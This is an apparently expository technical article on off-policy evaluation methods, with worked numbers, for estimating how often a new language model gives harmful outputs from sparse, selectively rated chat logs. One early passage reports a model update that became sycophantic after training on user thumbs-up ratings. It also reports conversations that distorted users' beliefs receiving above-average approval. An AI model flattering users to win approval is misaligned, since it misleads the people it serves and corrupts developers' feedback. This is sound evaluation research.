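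Sharma and colleagues examined ratings of potentially harmful conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*: the potential to give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over their personal decisions. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from December 2025 and, separately, more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Of the 1.5 million, 0.076% had a severe potential to distort beliefs.

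Among the rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, and found that the share was again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where users' actions or moral judgements no longer seemed to reflect their own values, probably because users expressed regret in many of these conversations. Users' ratings therefore often did not reflect harm that they were unaware of.

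The raters in this study chose to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less harmful reply. They rated whole conversations, not single responses. Initial screening removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the results do not cover compliance with dangerous requests, which is the harm in the running example.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how user approval can also mislead a developer during training. The update included a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its account of the failure, OpenAI judged that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses and had probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term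 feedback. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, so the case does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### What complaints can uncover

User feedback also helped expose the fault. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good before launch. After the rollout, the company spent two days monitoring early use, including user feedback, and by that Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

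Users' negative messages can also direct reviewers to conversations worth reading, as Nam and colleagues propose. When two people checked a sample of the automatic sentiment labels, they agreed with 85% of the negative ones. Conversations with negative sentiment were longer, at about ten turns compared with four for neutral ones.

A single complaint can prove that a failure exists, but to estimate how common such failures are, a developer needs to know what share of them users report. Complaints are most useful when the user is the person harmed, as with bad advice or an insulting reply. A user who wants and gets dangerous instructions that are likely to harm someone else has no reason to complain.

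### Why importance weights do not correct for missing ratings

Outcomes are *missing at random* if, given the recorded facts, the chance of observing an outcome does not depend on the outcome itself. Otherwise, they are *missing not at random*. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who rate only films they enjoy. If everyone who dislikes a comedy or a horror film leaves no rating, both genres receive only high ratings, and a recommender may treat them as equally well liked.

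Wang and colleagues prove, for decisions made over many steps, that ordinary off-policy estimates remain valid when data are missing at random, under suitable conditions, but can be biased when they are not. For a single response, the reason is easy to see. Write ρ(*x*, *y*) for the probability that a user rates response *y* to request *x*, and ρ̄ for the share of all the old model's responses that users rate. A response appears among the rated records in proportion to P(*x*) · π₀(*y* | *x*) · ρ(*x*, *y*). Applying IPS to those records gives an expected value of

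Σ P(*x*) · π₀(*y* | *x*) · [ρ(*x*, *y*) / ρ̄] · w(*x*, *y*) · *g*(*x*, *y*) = Σ P(*x*) · π(*y* | *x*) · *g*(*x*, *y*) · [ρ(*x*, *y*) / ρ̄].

The importance weight correctly replaces the old model's probabilities with the new model's. But the factor ρ / ρ̄ remains, because it describes users' decisions to rate, and the weight includes only the models' probabilities.

To see the effect in the running example, suppose that reviewers read all 10,000 rated conversations and label every response correctly. The ratings now only determine which conversations the reviewers see. Suppose also that users rate 1% of conversations overall but only 0.2% of harmful compliances, perhaps because people who have just obtained dangerous help don't want to draw attention to it. The old model gave 20 harmful outputs in a million responses, so an average of 0.04 of them appear among the rated conversations. Each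 has an importance weight of 3, and the expected estimate is

0.04 × 3 / 10,000 = 12 per million,

a fifth of the true rate of 60. A log a hundred times as large would give a more precise estimate of 12. SNIPS doesn't help either, because the total weight of the rated records is almost unchanged.

The ratio between the two models' apparent rates may still be right. The old model's apparent rate is 4 per million instead of 20, and the new model's is 12 instead of 60, so the new model still looks three times as harmful. This ratio is right only if users rate both models' harmful outputs equally often relative to the average. Suppose half of the old model's 20 harmful outputs are clumsy answers, which users rate as often as average, and half are polished ones, which users rate a tenth as often. If the new model gives 10 clumsy answers and 50 polished ones, the apparent rates are 11 and 15 per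 million, so the threefold rise looks like a rise of 36%.

### A second weight for the decision to rate

If the developer knows the probability of a rating, it can correct for missing ratings in the same way that IPS corrects for the choice of response. Each rated record gets a second weight of one over that probability:

Estimate = (1/*n*) · Σ (Rᵢ / ρᵢ) · wᵢ · *g*ᵢ,

where Rᵢ is 1 if the user rated the conversation and 0 if not, and *n* counts all the records, including the unrated ones. For a response with rating probability ρ, the average of R / ρ is 1, so the users' choice cancels out. In the running example, a rated harmful compliance stands for 1 / 0.002 = 500 similar ones. The expected estimate is 0.04 × 500 × 3 / 1,000,000, which is the correct 60 per million.

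The correction makes the estimate much noisier. About 96% of such logs contain no rated harmful output, so the estimate from them is zero. With one rated harmful output, the estimate is 1,500 per million. The standard deviation of the estimate is 300 per million, compared with 134 when users rated all conversations equally often.

The second weight requires that the probability of a rating depend only on recorded facts and be above zero for every kind of response that counts towards the rate. If users never rated harmful compliances, no weight could correct for the missing ratings. The developer also has to estimate the probability correctly. The developer can fit a predictor to the whole log, because the log records whether the user left a rating in each conversation.

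The condition on recorded facts is easier to meet for a safety label than for a user's reaction, because the label is a property of the text. The developer can in principle meet it by predicting the rating probability from the full text. In practice, the predictor might use only the topic, the length and the user's past behaviour. If it can't distinguish harmful compliances from ordinary answers, it will assign them all a probability of about 1%, and the estimate will stay at 12 per million. To improve the estimate, the predictor would have to detect harmful outputs, which is the labelling problem the developer hoped to avoid.

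Users can react differently to the same text. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same ordinary answer and 100 of them dislike it. If 3% of the dissatisfied users and 1% of the others leave a rating, the log will contain about three negative ratings and nine positive ones. A quarter of the raters dislike the answer, compared with a tenth of all users. Because every record has the same text, a predictor based on the text would give all the raters the same weight, and the estimated share of dissatisfied users would still be 25%.

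Wang and colleagues stress that analysts cannot tell from observed data alone whether outcomes are missing at random. Analysts have to argue for that assumption from what they know about the users and the system.

### Inferring the missing reactions

Earlier research treated scarce feedback as something to reconstruct. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, considered processes with many steps and a single human rating at the end, such as a course of treatment that a patient scores afterwards. They treated the final rating *G* as a sum of unseen reactions to the individual steps:

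*G* = *r*₀ + γ · *r*₁ + γ² · *r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reaction at step *t* and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight.

Many sets of reactions add up to the same rating. To choose among them, Gao and colleagues trained one neural network to give similar situations and actions similar representations. A second network reconstructed reactions that added up to the recorded rating and resembled those implied by the ratings of similar cases. The analyst can use the reconstructed reactions in any standard off-policy method.

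Reconstruction can reduce variance because the weight for a reaction at step 2 multiplies only the probability ratios up to that step, while the weight for a final rating multiplies the ratios of every step. In tests on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, tutoring for computer science students and a simulated question-answering task about images, the method was considerably more accurate than applying standard estimators directly. However, every process in this setting ended with a rating. The method divides a known rating among the steps, so it doesn't correct for users who never rate.

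*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) addresses outcomes whose value affects whether they are recorded. It uses what happens next as a *shadow variable*, a recorded quantity that is related to the missing outcome but, given that outcome and the other recorded facts, is unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. Under suitable conditions, an analyst can use this variable to recover the average outcome without modelling why outcomes are missing.

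In a chat log, the user's next message might serve as a shadow variable, since dissatisfied users tend to write more negative messages. But users who are busy typing that message may be less likely to press a rating button, whatever they think of the answer, which would violate the condition. Kireyev's results suggest another difficulty, because some users send no further message after a refusal. Wei and colleagues tested their method on simulated data and hospital records of sepsis patients, so its value for chat logs is unknown.

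### Bounds, random requests for feedback and random labels

If the developer can't defend any of these conditions, it can still report a range. Without assumptions about the unrated conversations, the range is too wide to be useful, because when users rate 1% of conversations, the other 99% could all be harmful or all be harmless. To narrow it, the developer has to state a limit on how selective users are about which conversations they rate.

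Write *k* for the frequency with which users rate harmful outputs, relative to the average. The apparent rate is then *k* times the true rate. An apparent rate of 12 per million could have any of these true rates behind it:

| How often users rate harmful outputs | True harmful-output rate |
|---|---|
| Five times as often as average | 2.4 per million |
| As often as average | 12 per million |
| Half as often | 24 per million |
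| A fifth as often | 60 per million |
| A twentieth as often | 240 per million |

If the developer assumes that the frequencies differ by at most a factor of 5 in either direction, the true rate lies between 2.4 and 60 per million. With a limit of 3, the range is 4 to 36, which excludes the true rate of 60. The developer can't tell from the data which limit is right, so they should state the limit they chose and explain why it is reasonable.

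A developer can also work backwards from a decision. If it would delay release at 50 harmful outputs per million, an apparent rate of 12 per million supports release only if users rate harmful outputs at least 24% as often as average. Kireyev used a similar calculation, developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, to test the effect of refusals. The calculation finds how many times a hidden difference between matched conversations would have to multiply the odds of refusal to overturn the result. Kireyev regards a factor of 3 or more as strong.

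These ranges do not account for sampling error. If the rated conversations contain no harmful outputs, as in 96% of the logs here, the apparent rate and every multiple of it are zero.

A developer can also ask randomly chosen users for feedback. It then knows the probability that it asked each person, but some will not reply. Suppose it asks 10,000 users about ordinary answers, 86.5% reply and 10% of those dislike the answer. Depending on what the others think, between 8.65% and 22.15% of all those asked dislike it. The width of this range equals the share who don't reply, so if only 1% replied, it would run from 0.1% to 99.1%. The opt-in test phase that OpenAI planned after the GPT-4o update could help find problems, but it would not show how common they are because volunteers are not a random sample.

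When a property can be judged from the text, the developer can avoid users' selectivity by labelling a random sample of all conversations, rated or not. The developer can also use these labels to measure how selective the ratings are, by comparing how often users rated each kind of response. A random sample of 10,000 responses from the old model would contain about 110 refusals, enough for a useful estimate of the refusal rate. It would contain only 0.2 harmful outputs on average, so estimating the rate of harmful outputs would require far more labels or a sample targeted at the conversations most likely to be harmful.

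## What can sparse records say about rare requests?

Even if users rated every kind of conversation equally often, the log would contain very few harmful outputs. Suppose again that users rate a random 1% of all conversations and that each rating correctly shows whether the response was harmful. The running example's 10,000 rated records then contain, on average, 10 dangerous requests and 0.2 harmful compliances.

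About 82% of such logs contain no harmful compliance, so the IPS estimate is zero. Another 16% contain exactly one case, which has a weight of 3, so the estimate is 3 / 10,000, or 300 per million. The remaining 2% give estimates of 600 per million or more. Over many logs, the estimates average to the true rate of 60 per million, but no single log can give an estimate between 0 and 300.

Comparing the two models doesn't help. In most logs, both estimates are zero. If one harmful compliance appears, the estimates are 100 per million for the old model and 300 for the new one. The threefold difference is correct, but it comes entirely from the importance weight, which the developer calculated from the models' probabilities. The rating shows only that this answer was harmful.

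### How large the log would have to be

Write p₀ for the old model's harmful-output rate, and suppose that every harmful output has the same weight w. The standard deviation of IPS is then about w · √(p₀ / *n*), and the rate it estimates is w · p₀. Dividing one by the other gives

relative standard deviation ≈ 1 / √(*n* · p₀),

where *n* · p₀ is the expected number of harmful outputs in the log. A relative standard deviation of 20%, or 12 per million in the running example, requires 25 of them.

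| Relative standard deviation | Harmful compliances needed | Rated records | Conversations, if users rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 20% | 25 | 1.25 million | 125 million |
| 10% | 100 | 5 million | 500 million |

The weight cancels out of the formula, so the log size needed depends on how often the *old* model gave harmful outputs. If it had given 2 per million instead of 20, each figure in the last two columns would be ten times as large. Developers whose old model was very safe therefore have the least evidence about the harms of its successor.

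These figures are also a best case, because they assume that both models word their harmful answers identically. If the wording differs by 3 nats, as in the earlier example, the required number of records rises by a factor of 403, from 125 million conversations to about 50 billion.

### Why the effective sample size stays high

As with the million-record log, the effective sample size (ESS) does not show how unreliable the estimate is. It is 99.7% of the 10,000 rated records, and replacing one ordinary answer with a harmful compliance moves the estimate from 0 to 300 per million but lowers the ESS by only about 4.

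To see why, divide the traffic into slices by type of request. The two models receive the same requests, so the weights average 1 within each slice. Write *s* for a slice's share of traffic and *m* for the mean squared weight within it. Then

*n* / ESS ≈ Σ *s* · *m*,

where the sum runs over the slices. Dangerous requests make up 0.1% of traffic, so their mean squared weight has almost no effect on the total. If it were 100, the dangerous records would be worth only 1% of their number, but the overall ESS would still be 91%.

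Calculating the ESS for dangerous requests alone is better but can still mislead. If the log contains no harmful compliances, all of the roughly 10 dangerous requests end in refusals, each with a weight of 0.959. The equal weights give these requests a perfect ESS only because the records that matter, the harmful compliances, are missing.

Landesberg and Narayan argue that, in general, the ESS that matters is the one in the regions relevant to the new model. For a harmful-output rate, the relevant records are the harmful outputs. If the log contains some, the relative standard deviation of the IPS estimate is about one divided by the square root of their ESS. If it contains none, the developer should report the count of zero next to any ESS.

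### Missing requests, rare responses and impossible responses

A harmful output can be absent from a log for three different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

**No user sent the request.** Suppose the dangerous requests fall evenly into 50 topics, each with 20 requests per million. The 10,000 rated records would contain no requests on about 41 of these topics. The weights cannot reveal this gap, because they average 1 over whatever requests the log contains. A larger log fills the gap for topics users already ask about, but not for kinds of misuse nobody has tried yet.

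**The old model almost never gave the response.** Suppose the old model complied with one dangerous request in 10,000 and the new model complies with 6%. Each compliance in the log then gets a weight of 600. Even if reviewers label all one million conversations, the log contains an average of 0.1 harmful compliances. About 90% of such logs would give an estimate of zero, and most of the others would give 600 per million. IPS is still unbiased, and a large enough log would give a good estimate, but reducing the relative standard deviation to 20% would take 250 million labelled conversations.

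**The old model could not give the response.** A filter may have replaced every draft of that kind, or top-p sampling may have removed a token in the response. In either case, the response's propensity is exactly zero, so even a very large log would not contain it.

Most logs look the same whether a propensity is very small or zero. To tell which it is, the developer has to check the old system's configuration or calculate the probability that the old system would have given each of the new model's responses.

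### What IPS and SNIPS estimate without support

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analysed logs from systems that never choose some actions. They expect most of the missing actions to be bad, because operators rule out bad actions to protect users. Developers likewise train and filter a model so that it won't give harmful answers, which removes support for the answers a safety estimate most needs to cover.

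Sachdeva and colleagues define the *support divergence*, *d*, as the share of the new model's responses that the old model could not have given. They prove that the expected IPS estimate falls short of the true rate by exactly the contribution of the unsupported responses, and that the expected mean weight is 1 − *d* instead of 1.

As the log grows, the numerator of SNIPS approaches the rate of harmful responses that have support, and its denominator approaches 1 − *d*. SNIPS therefore converges to the harmful-output rate *among supported responses*.

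For example, suppose that of every 100 responses by a new model, the old model could have given 90. These include 20 refusals and 2 harmful answers. The other 10 include 5 harmful answers. In a very large log, the estimates would be:

| | True rate | IPS | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 20% | 20% | 22.2% |
| Harmful outputs | 7% | 2% | 2.2% |

Both methods miss the 5 harmful answers that have no support. With IPS, the analyst can at least see a mean weight of 0.9. SNIPS divides by the mean weight and returns a plausible percentage, so the analyst sees no sign of the problem unless someone reports the mean weight separately.

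### Bounds for unsupported responses

The log contains no evidence about the unsupported responses, so anywhere from none to all of them may be harmful. If V_s is the expected IPS estimate, the true rate lies in the range

V_s ≤ V(π) ≤ V_s + *d*.

With SNIPS, the analyst first multiplies the estimate by 1 − *d* to get V_s. In the example above, the range is 2% to 12%.

A small *d* adds little uncertainty to the rate of a common outcome. If 0.1% of the new model's responses had no support, but all its refusals were supported, the refusal rate in the running example would lie between 0.59% and 0.69%. But 0.1% is 1,000 responses per million, so if the supported responses included 60 harmful outputs per million, the harmful-output rate could be anything from 60 to 1,060 per million. To keep the upper limit below twice the lower one, *d* would have to be less than 0.006%.

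The developer also has to estimate *d*. One option is to subtract the mean weight from 1, which requires no ratings or labels, so the developer can use all one million conversations. With only two possible responses, the mean weight has a standard deviation of 0.00005, so a *d* of 0.001 would be easy to detect. With long answers that differ by 3 nats, the standard deviation is about 0.02, twenty times that value of *d*.

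The formal guarantee is weaker still. Its accuracy depends on the smallest propensity that the old policy gave any supported action. Sachdeva and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.01 in their experiments. If the smallest propensity is 0.01, the guarantee requires about 184 million records to estimate *d* to within one percentage point with 95% probability. For a long text, the smallest propensity is so close to zero that the guarantee is useless. A developer that can run both models would do better to generate new responses and count how many the old system could not have given.

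### Remedies for missing support

Missing support can also mislead a developer choosing among candidates. Suppose one candidate produces 60 harmful outputs per million, all with support, while another produces 200, only 20 of them with support. With unlimited data, IPS estimates 60 for the first and 20 for the second, so the developer would choose the more harmful model. Training with IPS can go wrong in the same way, and Sachdeva and colleagues study three remedies.

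One remedy is to restrict the responses. The system sets the new model's probability to zero for any response that the old model could not have given, and rescales the others. The estimate is then unbiased for the restricted system, so it is relevant to a release only if the developer releases that system, which would have to check the old model's probabilities every time it answered. This remedy performed poorly in experiments with image classification and credit-card fraud data. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that the restriction often removed the best actions.

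A developer can instead extrapolate by filling in an outcome for each unsupported response, and the cautious choice is the worst possible outcome. Ordinary IPS in effect fills in zero. This is cautious when the outcome is a reward between 0 and 1, because zero is the worst case. But zero is the best case if the outcome is harm, so IPS then makes the new model look as safe as the log allows. Methods that average the outcomes of each action separately have the same problem, because most implementations enter zero for an action that never appears, as Nedelec and colleagues note.

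A less extreme approach is to use a judge's predictions for the unsupported responses. The doubly robust estimator does this automatically, because it has no logged residuals to correct the judge on those responses. The resulting bias is *d* times the judge's average error on them. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and a *d* of 0.1%, the judge adds 10 false alarms per million if all the unsupported responses are harmless. If they are all harmful, it misses 100 per million. Either error is far smaller than the 1,000-per-million range without a judge. But the calculation assumes the judge is as accurate on responses the old model could not give as on those it could, and only labels for the new model's own responses can test that.

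The third remedy is to consider only candidate policies with a *d* below some limit. The developer can apply this limit using the mean weight, without running the old model again. In the experiments, this remedy and DR both did well on both datasets. When Sachdeva and colleagues withheld features from the outcome predictor, DR became much less accurate, while the restriction on policies was unaffected because it uses no predictor. For safety, the limit would have to be tiny, since a *d* of 1% would allow up to 10,000 unseen harmful outputs per million. And if a developer has only one candidate and it exceeds the limit, they learn that the log is inadequate for evaluating the model, but not how harmful the model is.

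A developer can also collect the missing data. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) combines a log with online learning, in which a system tries actions and observes the results. With dangerous requests, trying the missing actions on real users exposes them to the risk that off-policy evaluation was meant to avoid, so how the developer collects the data matters a great deal.

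### The coverage-limited bound

Even with full support, an estimate is imprecise if the old model rarely gave the kinds of responses that the new model favours. Landesberg and Narayan express this as a lower bound on the standard error. Choose any set *T* of request–response pairs. For estimators that average importance-weighted outcomes,

standard error ≥ σ · [α / √(β · *n*)] · √(1 + χ²).

The terms have these meanings:

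- α is the share of the new model's records that fall in *T*, and β is the share of the old model's. The number of logged records in *T* is about β · *n*, so the bound grows as the old model's visits to *T* become rarer.
- χ² measures how differently the two models distribute their responses *within* *T*. It is zero if the weights in *T* are all equal.
- σ² is the smallest variance of the outcome for any fixed request and response in *T*. It measures how much the outcome varies when the text stays the same.

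The proof splits the variance of a weighted outcome into the two sources that Nedelec and colleagues separate, noise in the outcomes and chance in which texts enter the log:

Var₀(w · *g*) = E₀[w² · Var(*g* | *x*, *y*)] + Var₀(w · E[*g* | *x*, *y*]).

Landesberg and Narayan drop the second part, which can't be negative, and restrict the first to *T*, where the mean of w² is α² · (1 + χ²) / β.

The bound is informative for user reactions. Let *T* be compliance with dangerous requests, so that α is 60 per million, β is 20 per million and χ² is zero. With 10,000 rated records, α / √(β · *n*) is 134 per million. If half the users who receive such an answer dislike it, σ is 0.5, and these conversations alone give an IPS estimate of the overall dislike rate a standard error of at least 67 per million.

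For a safety label, however, the text determines the outcome, so σ is zero, which makes the lower bound zero. The actual standard deviation of the harmful-output rate is 134 per million, all of it from the part of the variance that the proof drops. Precision therefore depends on how many harmful outputs happen to enter the log, no matter how consistently reviewers label them.

### Measuring how much of the log resembles the new model

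To estimate β in practice, Landesberg and Narayan define *target-typicality coverage* (TTC). The developer calculates it in three steps:

1. For each of the new model's own responses, take the negative logarithm of its probability and divide by its length. A low value means that the new model finds the text typical.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these responses fall below.
3. Calculate the share of logged responses that fall below the same threshold.

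Two identical models would have a TTC of about 90%. Landesberg and Narayan recommend against relying on the log alone if the TTC is below 70%, a threshold they set for about 5,000 records and differences of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. In their benchmark, only the model identical to the old one passed:

| New policy | ESS after stabilising the weights | TTC | Reported inflation of the standard error | α / √β |
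|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical model | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Changed prompt | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| Larger model | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Unhelpful policy | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 | 1.8 |

The values in the last column follow from the definition of TTC, with α at 0.9 and β equal to the TTC, and are small compared with the reported inflation. If that inflation is the product of the two factors in the bound, most of it comes from mismatch *within* the typical region. Of the three policies that failed, the one with the changed prompt had by far the highest TTC but also the largest inflation. TTC is therefore a rough warning, and a developer whose policy passes the threshold should still examine the weights.

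Landesberg and Narayan also simulated texts of 25 to 400 tokens with exact importance weights. For medium and large differences between the models, the TTC fell from above 80% to below 1% as the texts grew longer, and the error of IPS rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Fresh responses from the new model gave an error of about 0.01 at every length. The comparison somewhat understates how well IPS can do, because the simulated outcome depended only on the first token, and an analyst who knew that could have used the weight for that token alone.

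For rare harms, TTC has the same weakness as the overall ESS. If the log had no typical responses to dangerous requests, which make up 0.1% of traffic, the TTC would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. The definition also leaves out the least typical tenth of the new model's responses, which could include all of its harmful outputs.

### Limits on every estimator

The coverage-limited bound applies only to weighted averages of outcomes, so another kind of estimator might do better. Statisticians work out how much better by calculating the *minimax risk*, which is the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee, however outcomes depend on responses.

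Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, proved a bound based on how often the log contains the relevant actions. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and any set *B* of actions,

minimax risk ≥ ¼ · π(*B*)² · P(no record falls in *B*),

where π(*B*) is the share of the new policy's actions that belong to *B*.

In the running example, suppose a developer knows that the new model complies with 60 dangerous requests per million, but has to learn from ratings whether those answers are harmful. The harmful-output rate is 60 per million if they all are and zero if none are. No such answer appears in 82% of logs, so in those logs the developer sees the same records in both cases and must give the same estimate. That estimate is wrong by at least 30 per million in one of the two cases. The root-mean-square error in the worse case is therefore at least 30 · √0.82,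 or 27 per million.

| Rated records | Expected harmful compliances | Chance of none | Lowest possible worst-case error | Standard deviation of IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 27 per million | 134 per million |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% | 11 per million | 42 per million |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion | close to 0 | 13 per million |

With 10,000 records, IPS is less accurate than a guess that ignores the ratings. A developer who knew that the rate was between 0 and 60 per million could always guess 30 per million and be off by at most 30.

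The same theorem shows that a log can guarantee little when there are very many possible responses. With a trillion possible responses and a log of a million records, there is always some new policy for which every estimator has a worst-case error of at least 30 percentage points. That policy gives only responses that the old policy rarely gave, whereas in practice a new policy usually resembles the one it replaces.

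These calculations treat all compliance with dangerous requests as a single action. If every request is different, the label of one answer need not reveal the label of another. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, studied this harder problem. When requests practically never repeat, and the log is large enough, they show that

minimax risk ≥ (E₀[w² · σ²] + E₀[w² · R²]) / (700 · *n*).

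Here σ² is the largest noise variance allowed for each request and response, and R is the highest average outcome that the analyst considers possible for that pair. The second term remains even if σ is zero, so the bound still applies when the text determines the label. If requests repeat often, the analyst can average the outcomes for each one, and the second term disappears.

If a developer doesn't know in advance which responses might be harmful, R is 1 for all of them. With 10,000 rated records in the running example, no method can then guarantee a root-mean-square error below about 380 per million, more than six times the new model's true rate. This worst case includes situations where harm is far more common than in the example. If the developer knows that only compliance with dangerous requests can be harmful, the theorem applies only to logs of more than 1.6 million records, so the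 count-based bound applies to smaller logs.

IPS and DR both match the bound for unrepeated requests up to a constant factor. Without further assumptions, no estimator can improve on them by more than that factor in the worst case. DR does better than IPS in practice because it uses patterns in real outcomes, which the worst case excludes.

Both bounds also assume that all evidence about outcomes comes from the log. They therefore apply to user satisfaction, but not to a harmful-output rate that the developer estimates by labelling the new model's own answers.

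## How uncertain is the estimate, and when should none be reported?

An estimated rate is of little use without a range of rates consistent with the records. Most analysts report a *normal interval*, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which should contain the true rate in 95% of logs. Its *hit rate* is the share of logs in which it actually contains the true rate.

For rare harms, the hit rate is far below 95%. In the running example it is about 18%, because 82% of logs with 10,000 rated records contain no harmful compliance. In those logs every weighted outcome is zero, so the estimated variance is also zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which misses the true rate of 60 per million. If the log contains one harmful compliance, the interval runs from −288 to 888 per million, which includes the true rate.

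Long answers cause a second failure, because a log rarely contains the large weights that produce most of the variance. When two models differ by 3 nats per response, half of the mean squared weight comes from weights above 8,100. A log of 10,000 records has about a 0.5% chance of containing a weight that large, so the standard error calculated from the log is nearly always too small.

The interval can miss the true value too often even in easier problems, where each policy chooses from a fixed list of labels. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro, 2019) reports results for 2,400 intervals on 40 classification datasets of this kind. The normal-approximation interval contained the true value 91.2% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

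### The rule of three with weights

Doctors face the same problem when a complication has not yet occurred. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons use 3/*n* as the upper 95% limit on a complication's rate after *n* operations without it, provided *n* is above 30. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 3.

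With no harmful compliances in 10,000 records, the old model's harmful-output rate is below about 300 per million with 95% confidence. If every harmful output has a weight of 3, the new model's rate is three times the old one's, so its upper limit is 900 per million, fifteen times the true rate.

The weights of harmful outputs usually vary. Write *M* for the largest weight that any harmful output could have. Each weighted outcome divided by *M* lies between 0 and 1, so the chance that all *n* are zero is at most (1 − V(π)/*M*)ⁿ. If the log contains no harmful output, the upper limit is

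V(π) ≤ 3*M* / *n*.

The developer can't get *M* from the largest weight in the log, because the log contains no harmful outputs. If the old model almost never complied and *M* is 600, the limit is 18%. Once *M* reaches a third of *n*, the limit is 100%. If the new model could make each token of a 300-token answer up to 10% more likely than the old one did, *M* would be 2.6 trillion.

A cautious upper limit can also lead to a bad decision. Suppose one model's limit is 900 per million because its log is small, while another's is 550 because a large log gives an estimated rate near 500. A developer who compares the limits would choose the second model, even if the first model's true rate is 60. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends stating prior knowledge openly and using the full range of plausible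 rates.

In the running example, suppose experience with earlier models suggests an exponential prior for the old model's rate, with a mean of 20 per million. This prior alone gives the new model an upper limit of 180 per million. Adding 10,000 records without a harmful compliance lowers the limit only to 150 per million, so most of the information comes from the prior. A developer who reports the limit of 150 should therefore report the prior too.

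### Bounds that need a maximum weight

The *empirical Bernstein bound* uses the variance in the log but adds a term for large values that the log might lack. If the weighted outcomes are independent and lie between 0 and *b*, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) ≤ IPS + √(2 · *s*² · ln(2/δ) / *n*) + 7 · *b* · ln(2/δ) / (3 · (*n* − 1)),

where *s*² is their sample variance. With no harmful compliances, the first two terms are zero. The third gives an upper limit of about 2,580 per million when *b* is 3. This is weaker than the rule of three, but the formula also works when the log contains harmful outputs with different weights.

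*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how badly the maximum weight can affect such a bound. Its example uses 100,000 records of a simulated control problem with 20 steps, so each weight is the product of 20 ratios, like the weight of a 20-token answer. The average weighted outcome was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. The resulting lower bound on performance was −129,703, although performance could not be below zero.

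*Empirical likelihood* asks which rates are compatible with the log. The analyst assigns a probability *q*ᵢ to each record and, for any proposed rate *v*, finds the assignment that fits the log best:

L(*v*) = max Σ ln *q*ᵢ, subject to Σ *q*ᵢ = 1, Σ *q*ᵢwᵢ = 1 and Σ *q*ᵢwᵢ*g*ᵢ = *v*.

The 95% interval contains every *v* for which L(*v*) is within 1.92 of its maximum. The assignment can also give some probability to one unseen record with the smallest or largest possible weight, so the analyst has to specify those two weights.

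In the classification tests by Karampatziakis and colleagues, the empirical likelihood interval contained the true value 97.5% of the time and was about as wide as the interval based on the normal distribution. An interval based on the maximum weight and the binomial distribution contained it 99.6% of the time but was typically nearly three times as wide. However, the guarantee for empirical likelihood holds only as the log grows. When an unweighted count is zero, the method gives an upper limit of 1.92/*n* instead of 3/*n*, but an event with a rate of 1.92/*n* has a 15% chance of not appearing in the log.

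### Bounds from the harmless records

Thomas and colleagues remove the maximum weight by capping each weighted outcome at a number *c* and applying the Bernstein formula to the capped values. They choose *c* using a twentieth of the records and calculate the bound from the rest. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. In the control problem, capping raised the bound from −129,703 to 0.154.

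A lower bound is cautious for a reward, but harm needs an upper bound. To get one, the analyst can calculate a lower bound on the rate of harmless outputs from w · (1 − *g*) and subtract it from 1. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) calls this the mirroring trick. It needs no limit on the weights of harmful outputs, because if harmless records account for nearly all of the expected total weight, harmful ones can account for only a little.

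In the running example, the mirrored Bernstein bound averages about 2,300 per million with a cap just above 1. The bound is almost useless for long answers. At 3 nats, the best cap is near 70, and even if all 10,000 logged answers were harmless, the typical upper limit on the new model's harmful-output rate would be about 37%.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also avoid a maximum weight, by starting from SNIPS. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−*x*), and with any negative value replaced by zero,

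V(π) ≥ B · (SNIPS − ε) − √(*x* / (2*n*)),

ε = √(2 · (S + U) · (*x* + ½ · ln(1 + S/U))).

S measures how heavily the total weight is concentrated in a few records, U is the expected value of S for the recorded requests, and B is a correction for bias that is at most 1. To calculate them, the analyst repeatedly draws new responses from the old model. In a test with 10,000 records and an ESS of 655, the bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions. The lower limit from empirical likelihood was closer to the true value on average, but exceeded it too often at high confidence levels.

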